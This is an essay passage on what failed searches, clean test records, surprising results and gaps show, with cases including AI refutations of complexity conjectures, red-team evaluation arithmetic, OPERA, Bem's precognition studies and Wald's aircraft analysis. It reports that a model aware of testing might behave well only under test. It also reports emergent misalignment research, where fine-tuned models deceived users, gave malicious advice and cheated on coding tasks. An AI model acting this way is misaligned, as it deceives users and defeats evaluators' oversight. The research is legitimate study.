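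Van Basshuysen (2015) raises a more basic objection in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*. He asks why the number of rivals should affect a theory's probability at all, since scientists do not pick theories at random. In his view, anyone who accepts that link has already accepted evidence from outside the theory's subject matter, which is what the argument was supposed to justify.

He also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely theories, five of which imply some background claim. Evidence then eliminates one of those five. Ordinary updating raises each of the remaining nine to 11.1%. He then lowers the other four theories that imply the background claim to 9.9%, below their original 10%, because that claim has also become less likely. But it became less likely only because of the elimination, so he counts the same evidence twice. His broader point still holds when the evidence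 that refutes a rival also counts against something the surviving theory assumes.

Van Basshuysen's complaint matters less when people are looking for a mistake in a piece of work. They are only asking whether any serious flaw exists, so they don't have to argue from the number of rivals to the truth of a theory. Menon's objection still applies fully, because the value of a failed search depends entirely on how likely it was to succeed.

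Dawid and his co-authors had already granted much of this. They say the argument is unlikely to be strong without further support, and they tentatively suggest a meta-inductive argument, which reasons from how comparable theories have turned out. One favourable case is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some elementary particles have mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists expected an experiment to confirm it, largely because they could find no other account that fitted their data, and the Large Hadron Collider confirmed it in 2012. Such a success is some evidence about how well particle physicists search for alternatives. How far it applies to other fields depends on their own records.

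### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models refuted a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on for decades. The conjecture concerned *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all be satisfied at once. Each condition offers up to three ways to satisfy it, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". There are 2ⁿ ways to set *n* variables, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as *n* grows.

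In August 2026, the best known method took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a collection of open problems. For 100 variables, that reduces roughly 10³⁰ steps to about 4 × 10¹¹. But the number of steps still grew exponentially, as it had for every earlier method. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, or ETH, the conjecture that this growth is unavoidable. Formally, the conjecture is that there is some constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case.

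On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this limit, with a proof in Lean. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that the exponent in its running time grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). This is a shrinking fraction of *n* as *n* increases, so no constant *c* works. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that on 16 October one of its models had found, without human input, an algorithm that also refutes ETH.

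Two years earlier, Fortnow's co-blogger, Bill Gasarch, had written down why people believed ETH and two similar conjectures. He published the note unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first reason he listed for each was that lots of people had worked on the problem without success, which he called "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". He found another reason more compelling for P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture of this kind, which was that a fast algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP would give fast algorithms for every problem in that huge class. He had only his own opinion to offer in place of such a reason for the other three conjectures.

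All three conjectures were refuted within a month. One was that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps, but Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about *n*^1.9992. Another was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about *n*³ steps, which Anthropic reduced to *n*^2.9995. Between 15 and 20 other problems were equivalent to each of these, so a breakthrough on any of them would have refuted the corresponding conjecture. The search was therefore broader than the number of people working on the original problems suggests, and it still missed the faster algorithms.

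The improvements to those two problems are tiny. Gasarch still doubts that anyone can do much better, and suggests new conjectures with limits of *n*^1.5 and *n*^2.5. That doubt is reasonable, since searchers are more likely to overlook a small improvement than a large one. But the new conjectures again rest mainly on nobody having found anything better.

People missed the 3-SAT algorithm for a long time even though they could have understood it. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days of OpenAI's announcement. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, though they had used ChatGPT extensively. Finding the idea seems to have been much harder than following it, as one would expect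 if experts had been looking in the wrong places. But the speed of the later proofs is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who know that a proof exists can search for it with much more confidence.

Running this algorithm could not have exposed the error in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. Anyone who ran it would see the same behaviour as if ETH were true. Szeider also checked whether the theorem statement in Lean expresses the intended result, which Lean's kernel cannot check, and found that it does, with a slightly weaker bound.

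Researchers had also used ETH to show that many other problems are hard, including finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network. Like Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers that all assume one theory, these results depended on a shared assumption. They have now lost that support, but as Fortnow points out, their conclusions may still be true. The new algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest round trip for a travelling salesman.

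### Long failures that pointed the right way

These refutations are a selected sample, so they do not show that long failures usually mislead. The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in early October solved 372 major open problems, but its models had solved fewer than 10% of the problems they attempted, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). A conjecture that survives an AI search gets much less attention than one that is refuted. The same release also included a proof of the unique games conjecture, another of Gasarch's favourite assumptions about which problems are hard, so he was right about one of four.

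Matrix multiplication is another example. The time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* grids of numbers grows roughly as a power of *n*, and in October OpenAI reduced the best known power to 2.25. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch says that another 23 or 35 days without improvement would have made him think 2.25 might be the true limit. It had not occurred to him that somebody might prove it. OpenAI then proved it, so the conclusion he would have drawn from the lack of improvement would have been correct.

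He compares this with the ancient problem of dividing an angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. Mathematicians correctly believed for a long time that this was impossible, although they had no idea how to prove it.

Failure alone did not distinguish ETH from these cases. Proofs did, and a proof of impossibility covers methods that nobody has thought of.

### The HAWK signature scheme

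Cryptographers can rarely prove that a new design is secure. They trust it largely because experts have tried to break it and failed. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for confirming who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK. According to Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026), the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000, and halved HAWK's effective key strength. No system in use was affected.

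The length of a search, whether two years or 60 hours, does not measure how likely it was to succeed. Two years of review could involve many people trying different ideas or a few people repeating familiar ones. The HAWK result shows that the human reviewers had missed something a different checker could find. It does not show whether they were blind to it or would have found it with another year of review.

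Anthropic announced a second result at the same time, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses both. The full version of AES, a US standard since 2001, remained unbroken. This fits the idea that a longer and more varied search gives stronger evidence when it finds no error, though two cases are too few to test it. The model may also share some blind spots with the cryptographers whose work it learned from.

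### What a clean test record can show

Nobody knows how likely cryptographers were to find the flaw in HAWK, but the chance of a repeated test missing a fault is sometimes easier to calculate. If a system fails at random on a fraction *p* of occasions, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* clean tests, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. After 300 clean tests, for example, the limit is about 1%.

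This is a ceiling, which is hard to get with other methods, but it is valid only if the test registers every failure. If the test registers only a fraction *s* of them, the ceiling becomes 3/(*sn*).

| Share of failures that the test registers | Ceiling after 300 clean tests | Ceiling after 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | none | 1% |
| 0% | none | none |

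The last row describes a blind spot. The clean record is the same in every row, so *s* has to be estimated from other evidence.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. She defines a test's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, given a limited testing budget. If the model produces harm at a rate *p*₁ when it is risky and *p*₀ when it is acceptable, *n* clean answers multiply the odds that it is risky by

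[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

The closer this is to 1, the less the clean record shows. Here are the results, starting from even odds, for 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark.

| Harm rate if risky | Harm rate if acceptable | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the model is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

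A clean record is strong evidence about common harms. In the first row, even one harmful answer in 520 would favour the acceptable rate, because a risky model should produce about five. A clean record is very weak evidence about rare harms. Over 100,000 prompts, it would halve the odds that the model is risky only if a risky model's harm rate were at least about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

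A test that better distinguishes risky models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. If skilled testers would provoke harm from a risky model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. At the rates in the table's second row, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts to reduce the odds as much. But if the testers would succeed 90% of the time against either model, a failed attempt is no evidence of which one they faced.

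The same is true when a test is equally unlikely to report a fault whether or not one exists. The two rates are then equal, so the fraction in the brackets is 1 and stays 1 when raised to any power, which means a million clean runs would not change the odds.

People usually don't know whether a test is blind to a fault. Suppose they think there is a probability *b* that it is, and that otherwise it detects an existing fault with probability *q* on each run and never raises a false alarm. Then *n* clean runs multiply the odds that the fault exists by

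*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero but the first does not, so a clean record can reduce the odds of a fault by at most a factor of 1/*b*. If *b* is 60%, someone who starts from even odds can never be more than 62.5% confident that there is no fault, the same limit as for the critics of the proof. Reaching 99.9% would require a *b* of about 0.1% or less.

Clean runs are also weaker evidence if they are not independent. Kaur points out that a model that recognises it is being tested might adopt a single policy of behaving well throughout. Thousands of clean answers could then reflect one decision, and more prompts of the same kind would add little evidence.

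Repeated checks that find no error cannot show that the checkers are unlikely to share a blind spot, because each such result slightly raises the probability that they do. Detecting deliberately planted errors can show this, but only for kinds of error that people already know about.

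## When a surprising result points to something nobody has thought of

A result that contradicts every known explanation can show that something is missing before anyone knows what it is. By 1900 physicists could see from observations such as the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect that something in Newtonian physics was wrong, although they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, use this example to argue that scientists can find a theory inadequate without having a rival to compare it with.

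### Checking a model without a rival

Bayesian updating estimates quantities inside a model, on the assumption that the model is right. In 1980, the statistician George Box argued for testing that assumption by comparing the data with what the model predicts. Gelman and Shalizi follow him, and recommend comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model.

Suppose a laboratory runs an experiment 20 times, and the first ten runs succeed while the last ten fail. The laboratory's model is that each run succeeds independently, with the same unknown probability θ, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. A *predictive check* of this model has four steps:

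1. Fit the model to the data *y*. This gives a distribution *p*(θ | *y*), centred here on 50%.
2. Draw a value of θ from that distribution, simulate 20 new runs with it, and repeat this many times.
3. Choose a feature *T* to compare, such as the number of times that the outcome changes from one run to the next. The real data have one change.
4. Find the share of simulated data sets that are at least as extreme as the real one.

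Only about one simulated set in 1,900 has one change or none, so the model is probably wrong. The laboratory could notice the problem without thinking of a possible cause, such as a sensor failing after the tenth run.

The check found the problem only because it looked at the order of the results. Comparing the number of successes would have revealed nothing wrong, because the fitted model predicts ten out of 20. Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, explains that probability alone does not determine which feature to check. At a success rate of 50%, ten successes followed by ten failures is as probable as any particular jumbled sequence, about one in a million, so somebody has to decide that long runs matter. A predictive check needs no rival theory, but it can miss a flaw if nobody thinks to measure the feature that the flaw affects.

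Graphs help because people can notice patterns in them that they weren't looking for. Gelman studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias, using a standard model in which redrawing shifts the bias by the same amount everywhere. A plot showed that bias before an election predicted bias afterwards much more strongly where districts had stayed the same. Redrawing them mainly reduced bias, whichever party it had favoured. Gelman and Shalizi stress that the plot ruled out the standard model before anyone had specified an alternative.

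### How much a surprise should count

Many Bayesians reject such checks. Gelman and Shalizi quote one textbook's claim that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". They object that improbable things happen constantly, so improbability alone is not evidence. *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a lottery winner. An honest win is very improbable, but so is learning the winning number in advance, and only a comparison of the two could justify an accusation of cheating.

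The arithmetic shows how much depends on the alternative. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.001 under every known explanation, and that "something else", the catch-all hypothesis, starts at 2%. If "something else" would produce the result with probability *p*, the new odds on it are

(0.02 × *p*) / (0.98 × 0.001).

| Chance of the result under "something else" | New odds on "something else" | New probability |
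|---|---|---|
| certain | about 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | about 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 to 490 | 0.2% |

In the fourth row, the surprising result leaves the probability of "something else" unchanged, because "something else" predicts the result only as well as the known explanations do. In the last row, the result makes "something else" less likely.

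As with any catch-all, *p* has to be a guess. If a measurement could come out in a thousand ways and an unknown cause is equally likely to produce any of them, *p* is 0.001 and the odds don't change. A larger *p* is justified only if there is reason to think that unknown causes would tend to produce this sort of result. There is such a reason in the laboratory's case, because many different causes, including ones nobody has listed, would make neighbouring runs resemble each other.

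Gelman and Shalizi accept that a "none of the above" hypothesis would greatly change the calculation, and they would not rely on such a hypothesis for that reason. They would instead use the misfit to find out what is wrong with the model and then improve it. That is sensible advice when there is time to keep investigating, but a reader who has to decide now whether to trust the work still needs a probability. The table shows how much that probability can depend on a guess about *p*.

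### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

The calculation also assumes that the result is improbable under *every* known explanation, including mundane ones such as a broken instrument. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent about 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under Gran Sasso in Italy were arriving about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would. Chance was a very unlikely explanation. The result also conflicted with relativity and with observations of a supernova in 1987, whose neutrinos had reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light.

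The team repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed one possible source of error, and got nearly the same result. Early in 2012 the team found that a badly connected optical fibre in the timing system had made the neutrinos appear about 73 billionths of a second early. A clock running at slightly the wrong rate had partly offset this error. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos no longer appeared to travel faster than light, and other detectors at Gran Sasso also found no sign that they did.

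The autumn repeat used the same faulty timing system, so it reproduced the error. The surprising result came from a fault in one experiment's equipment and revealed nothing new about neutrinos.

Pierre Duhem explained why a surprising result cannot by itself show what is wrong. Physicists predict an arrival time from a theory and many other assumptions about the distance, the clocks, the cables and the analysis. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the other assumptions must be false, but the failure doesn't show which. This is known as *Duhem's problem*.

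How likely each explanation seems after a surprising result depends on what people already believed. Suppose a physicist had given a 5% probability to an undetected timing fault and 2% to unknown physics, and thought such a result would appear one time in ten if either were present and one time in a thousand if neither were. After the announcement, the timing fault would rise to 63% and unknown physics to 25%, with 12% left for chance. Both rise by the same factor, so the timing fault remains the more likely of the two. To tell them apart, physicists had to inspect the equipment and use detectors with their own timing.

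### Precognition and the methods of psychology

Also in 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on *precognition*, the supposed ability to sense future events. In the first, 100 people guessed which side of a screen a picture would later appear on. They were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In another, people were better at remembering words that they went on to practise only after the memory test. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

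LeBel and Peters (2011), in *Fearing the Future of Empirical Psychology*, found that Bem's work met or exceeded the usual standards of the field. Psychologists therefore had to revise their beliefs about either time and causality or their own methods.

Most people had strong reasons to doubt precognition. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculate that a gambler who could predict roulette colours 53.1% of the time would have a 48.6% chance of turning €100 into €1 million with €10 bets, yet casinos still make profits. Their paper assigns precognition a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ to illustrate how a sceptic might reason.

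If precognition does not exist and each experiment really had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least eight of the nine would succeed about once in three billion times. For a sceptic who gave precognition a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, even that fluke is billions of times more probable than precognition. But if the sceptic also gave a 10% probability to the field's methods being much looser than advertised, and thought that loose methods would produce such results one time in a thousand, then loose methods would be about 300,000 times more probable than a fluke. The sceptic should therefore attribute nearly all of the surprise to the methods.

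Wagenmakers and colleagues pointed to specific faults in Bem's work to support this. The first experiment had also used neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, but only the erotic ones showed an effect. If another category had shown one, Bem might have explained the results differently. Some later experiments tested for differences between men and women, although Bem wrote that earlier research had shown no consistent ones. When Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed the data with a test that compares "no effect" with a stated alternative, they found that the evidence was nearly always too weak to matter.

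Replications gave firmer support to the sceptical conclusion. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reports three attempts to reproduce one of the memory experiments, with 150 people in all, which found no effect. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* describes a later project that repeated the first experiment in several laboratories, using a design that supporters and opponents of Bem's hypothesis had agreed on in advance. People guessed correctly 49.89% of the time. But *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a small overall effect in favour of precognition. Someone who already doubts how psychologists select and report experiments will also doubt this combined result.

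*Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* recounts that Bem's results convinced few scientists that precognition exists but spread mistrust of methods that many social psychologists used. The results had this effect because people had strong reasons, independent of psychology experiments, to expect no precognition. If the same methods had produced a false but plausible finding about memory, few people would have been alarmed. Surprises therefore reveal a faulty method only when it happens to produce a conclusion that people already have good reason to reject.

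### How surprises get explained away

Blaming the method was reasonable in Bem's case, but LeBel and Peters describe how psychologists do the same with ordinary results that they dislike. A researcher treats an experiment that supports their theory as evidence about the mind, but if the experiment fails, they suspect the procedure, change something and try again. They dismiss the failed experiment as a flawed pilot study and leave it unpublished. The researcher need not be dishonest, because when instruments are untested and procedures are new each time, something could always have gone wrong.

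At a 5% false-positive rate, a researcher who makes 14 attempts to find an effect that does not exist has slightly more than an even chance of at least one success. The field could have taken thirteen surprising failures as a warning, but readers see only the success.

LeBel and Peters recommend testing instruments separately before using them to test a theory, and repeating experiments without changing the procedure. An instrument that has already passed its own tests is harder to blame for an unwelcome result. The same steps would help someone who suspects a shared blind spot, because they rule out some of the ordinary explanations on Duhem's list.

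Researchers also need to record their predictions before seeing the results. The surprise calculation depends on how probable a result was under the known explanations, and people who already know the result can persuade themselves that they would have expected it. Searching the data for oddities, on the other hand, can make a result seem more surprising than it is. Someone who examines 1,000 independent features of a data set, each with a 0.001 chance of looking so odd, has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If the laboratory with the 20 runs noticed the pattern before deciding to count changes, its figure of one in 1,900 overstates the surprise. It could still test the pattern on 20 new runs.

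### Models that turned broadly harmful

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then sometimes behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, such as deceiving people, giving malicious advice and praising Nazis.

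The researchers found this by accident. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says he knows of no theory that had predicted it. His team also ran a small survey asking people to predict the result, without telling them the team already had it, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans gives no figures, so the survey supports the claim that the result was surprising but doesn't show how surprising it was.

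Control experiments narrowed the possible causes. Training on secure versions of the same code did not make the model misbehave, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class mostly did not either. Unlike OPERA's surprising result, this one was not confined to one laboratory's set-up. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks in realistic training. Evans also reports that Anthropic later discovered unintended misalignment in models it had trained to answer every request and was already using internally.

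Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the behaviour to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to harmful characters, such as a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening these patterns makes the model behave worse or better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

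In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They used the original model's internal representations, from before the extra training, to measure how close each test question was to the harmful training data. The closer a question was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, changed how often models misbehaved.

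Li and colleagues' method predicts which questions will draw harmful answers, now that the effect is known. They call the phenomenon predictable, but their method does not show that anyone could have foreseen the effect in 2024.

Other findings complicate both accounts. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that training on unusual aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of a model's coherent answers misaligned. That is similar to the 4% that earlier work reported after training on harmful code, so malicious content may not be necessary to cause misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that the apparent reversal was largely due to differences in answer length.

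The original surprise was a correct sign that researchers did not understand how the effects of training on a narrow task spread to other behaviour. After more than a year of work, they have found several factors that influence this spread but have not settled which assumption was wrong.

### How well people and AI models predict research

Surprises would be easier to interpret if researchers routinely recorded forecasts. Several recent studies have collected forecasts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. AI models answered 14% to 26% of them correctly, and human experts answered about 20% correctly.

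Most of this joint failure doesn't indicate a shared blind spot, because the experts usually knew when they couldn't predict the outcome. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The informative cases are the roughly one in five in that last group that the experts got wrong despite thinking the answer could be worked out. The models' ratings of their own answers did little to indicate which answers were right, but the models also did better on the questions that experts considered predictable.

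Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts which of two AI research ideas had worked better. The majority of five experts was right on 48.9% of 45 difficult pairs, about the same as tossing a coin. Five people guessing at random would each agree with their majority 68.75% of the time on average, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The experts agreed with theirs 75.1% of the time, so most of their agreement can be explained without assuming that they shared the same mistaken intuitions. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of earlier papers was right on 64.4% of the same pairs, so some of what the experts missed was predictable from published work.

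Newer models do better at predicting the results of machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much each of 269 changes to a program would alter its score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions had a squared correlation of 0.49 with the actual changes.

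All five models underestimated large changes, but this is not by itself evidence of a shared blind spot, because a forecaster who is rightly unsure should predict less than the largest changes that occur. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. The models were nevertheless overconfident in their boldest predictions. The slope of Opus 5.5's predictions against the outcomes was 0.61. Dividing the squared correlation, 0.49, by 0.61 gives the slope of the outcomes against the predictions, about 0.8, so when the model predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged only about 0.8. For the other four models, the figure is between 0.62 and 0.72.

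In social science, the shared error is in the other direction. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* reports that GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did, but systematically overestimated effect sizes.

Some prediction error comes from chance and would remain even if nobody had overlooked anything. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, estimated how much by repeating 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each. On their scale, always predicting that the last score will recur gives an error of 0.61, and randomness in training and scoring makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while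 Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An AI researcher that doesn't know how much results normally vary can mistake noise for a discovery or dismiss a real anomaly as noise.

Forecasts would be most useful for finding shared blind spots if experts and models each gave probabilities in advance, and someone then examined the results that both had confidently ruled out. If results that both gave a 1% chance occurred 10% of the time, they would be missing something in common. The fault might still lie in the experiments. Almost everyone would have predicted that participants in Bem's precognition experiments would guess no better than chance. They would have been right about precognition and wrong only about what results psychology's methods could produce.

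Even a good forecasting record would cover only experiments that somebody had thought worth running.

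## Gaps and unexplained remainders in what has been examined

A record of what people have checked can show that something is missing. It may contain no findings where one would expect some, the checkers' own filters may have set aside an unusual number of results, or the known parts may not add up to a known total. The evidence for an error may also lie in material that no checker received.

To notice a gap or an unexplained remainder, somebody has to compare the record with what they would expect full coverage to look like. A flat discovery curve involves no such comparison, so it looks the same whether no flaws remain or the checkers can't see the ones that do. But the expectation may be wrong, and if it comes from people who share the blind spot, they may see no gap.

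### Bullet holes in returning aircraft

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate which parts of a plane were most vulnerable when analysts could inspect only the planes that came back. The Center for Naval Analyses later reprinted his memoranda as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

In his invented example, 400 planes fly a mission and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four, which makes 202 hits. Wald first estimates *q*, the chance that a plane survives a single hit, assuming that earlier hits make no difference. If 29 planes returned with two hits, about 29/*q*² must have received two. Since 160 planes either took a hit or never came back,

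68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160,

and *q* is about 0.85.

He then assumes that hits fall evenly over the plane's surface. The engines make up 27% of the surface, so they should receive 27% of the hits, but they have only 19% of the hits on returning planes.

| Part | Share of surface | Hits on returning planes | Share of those hits | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
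| Engines | 27% | 39 | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 54 | 27% | 2% |

Planes survive about 85 of every 100 hits, and 19.3% of those 85, or about 16, are on the engines. About 27 of the 100 hits struck the engines, so planes survive only about 61% of engine hits. Returning planes have fewer engine holes than expected because many planes with engine damage never came back.

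This conclusion depends on hits being spread evenly, which no one can confirm from the returning planes. Wald notes that if those planes were damaged in only one of two areas, the enemy might never have hit the other, or every hit there might have been fatal. In his example, if only 19% of all hits struck the engines, an engine hit would be no more dangerous than an average hit. He suggests calculating the spread from how the enemy's guns scatter fire, or measuring it by firing dummy bullets at a plane.

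Even without knowing the spread, analysts can use the number of lost planes to set a ceiling on how often a hit to a given part downs a plane. If no plane took more than one engine hit, the ceiling for engine hits is 51%, because even if they caused all 41 losses, 39 of the 80 planes hit there still returned. But if returning planes had no holes in some part, the ceiling for that part would be 100%, so the calculation wouldn't help with the part analysts would worry about most.

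A list of flaws found in research is ambiguous in the same way. If reviewers of a hundred papers report many statistical errors and no measurement errors, the measurements may be sound, or the reviewers may be unable to see what is wrong with them. Planting measurement errors would help to distinguish these cases. Reviewers are still worse off than Wald, who could notice that one part of the plane had too few holes because he had a complete list of its parts, while nobody has a complete list of the ways research can go wrong.

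### Ozone readings that NASA's software flagged

In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues reported a large decline in springtime ozone over Halley Bay, a British station in Antarctica. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978. In the popular version, which appears in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA had programmed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. Its scientists found the low values only when they went back through the full record.

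For *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Pukelsheim (1990) asked NASA what had happened. Richard McPeters, who led its ozone team, replied that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, but did not delete them. Nobody had reliably measured such low values before 1983. In July 1984, while processing data from the previous October, the team noticed a sudden increase in flags. They compared the readings with the only ground data they had, which came from the South Pole station and showed 300 units. That figure was wrong because the station had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but it made the team doubt the satellite. McPeters traces the popular story that the software deleted the readings to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

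*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) adds that Halley Bay did not send its data to the international archive that NASA used. New readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite in October 1984, and the team submitted a conference abstract in December, five months before Farman's paper appeared. RealClimate (2017) also concludes that NASA noticed and investigated the flags, but it relies on statements from the same scientists, so it adds little independent support. The scientists had a reputation to protect and their accounts differ slightly on dates, but the conference abstract and a 1986 paper that withdrew the South Pole data support those accounts.

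The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, so some flags were normal. The sudden increase in flags and their concentration over Antarctica mattered because random faults would have been more scattered. The team could notice this pattern without knowing what was destroying the ozone. If the software had deleted the readings, there would have been no flags to count.

The filter reflected what scientists expected. The software calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process readings far outside that range. Most scientists expected industrial chemicals to reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade. When the satellite and the ground station disagreed, the false reading looked more normal than the correct one.

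Researchers could keep the data points they exclude, the runs they abandon and the objections they dismiss, then check whether these cluster around one method, date or machine. This can reveal a problem that the checkers registered and set aside, but it can't reveal one that left no trace in any reading.

### Remainders against a known total

If people know a total independently, they can put an upper limit on how much their account of it leaves out, even without knowing what is missing. Suppose a household's electricity meter shows 100 units and the known appliances account for 95. If both figures are right, the appliances that everyone in the household has overlooked use 5 units in total, so none of them uses more than 5.

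The ceiling fails if something unknown lowers the total. A forgotten solar panel that supplies 20 units would reduce the meter reading by 20, so the unknown appliances could be using 25. The ceiling also fails if somebody has overestimated how much the known appliances use, because the excess would hide an equal amount of unknown use.

Climate scientists use the same kind of accounting for carbon. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* estimates how much carbon people emitted in 2025 and, separately, where it went.

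| Carbon in 2025 | Billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| Emitted by fossil fuels and cement | 10.5 ± 0.5 |
| Emitted by changes in land use | 1.2 ± 0.7 |
| Added to the atmosphere | 4.4 ± 0.2 |
| Absorbed by the ocean | 3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Absorbed by the land | 3.6 ± 0.9 |
| Left over | 0.5 |

The remainder is about 4% of emissions, but the estimates could have missed much more uptake than that because every entry is uncertain. If the errors are independent, the remainder has a standard error of about 1.4 billion tonnes. At two standard errors, the missed uptake could be a net 3.4 billion tonnes, more than the ocean absorbed.

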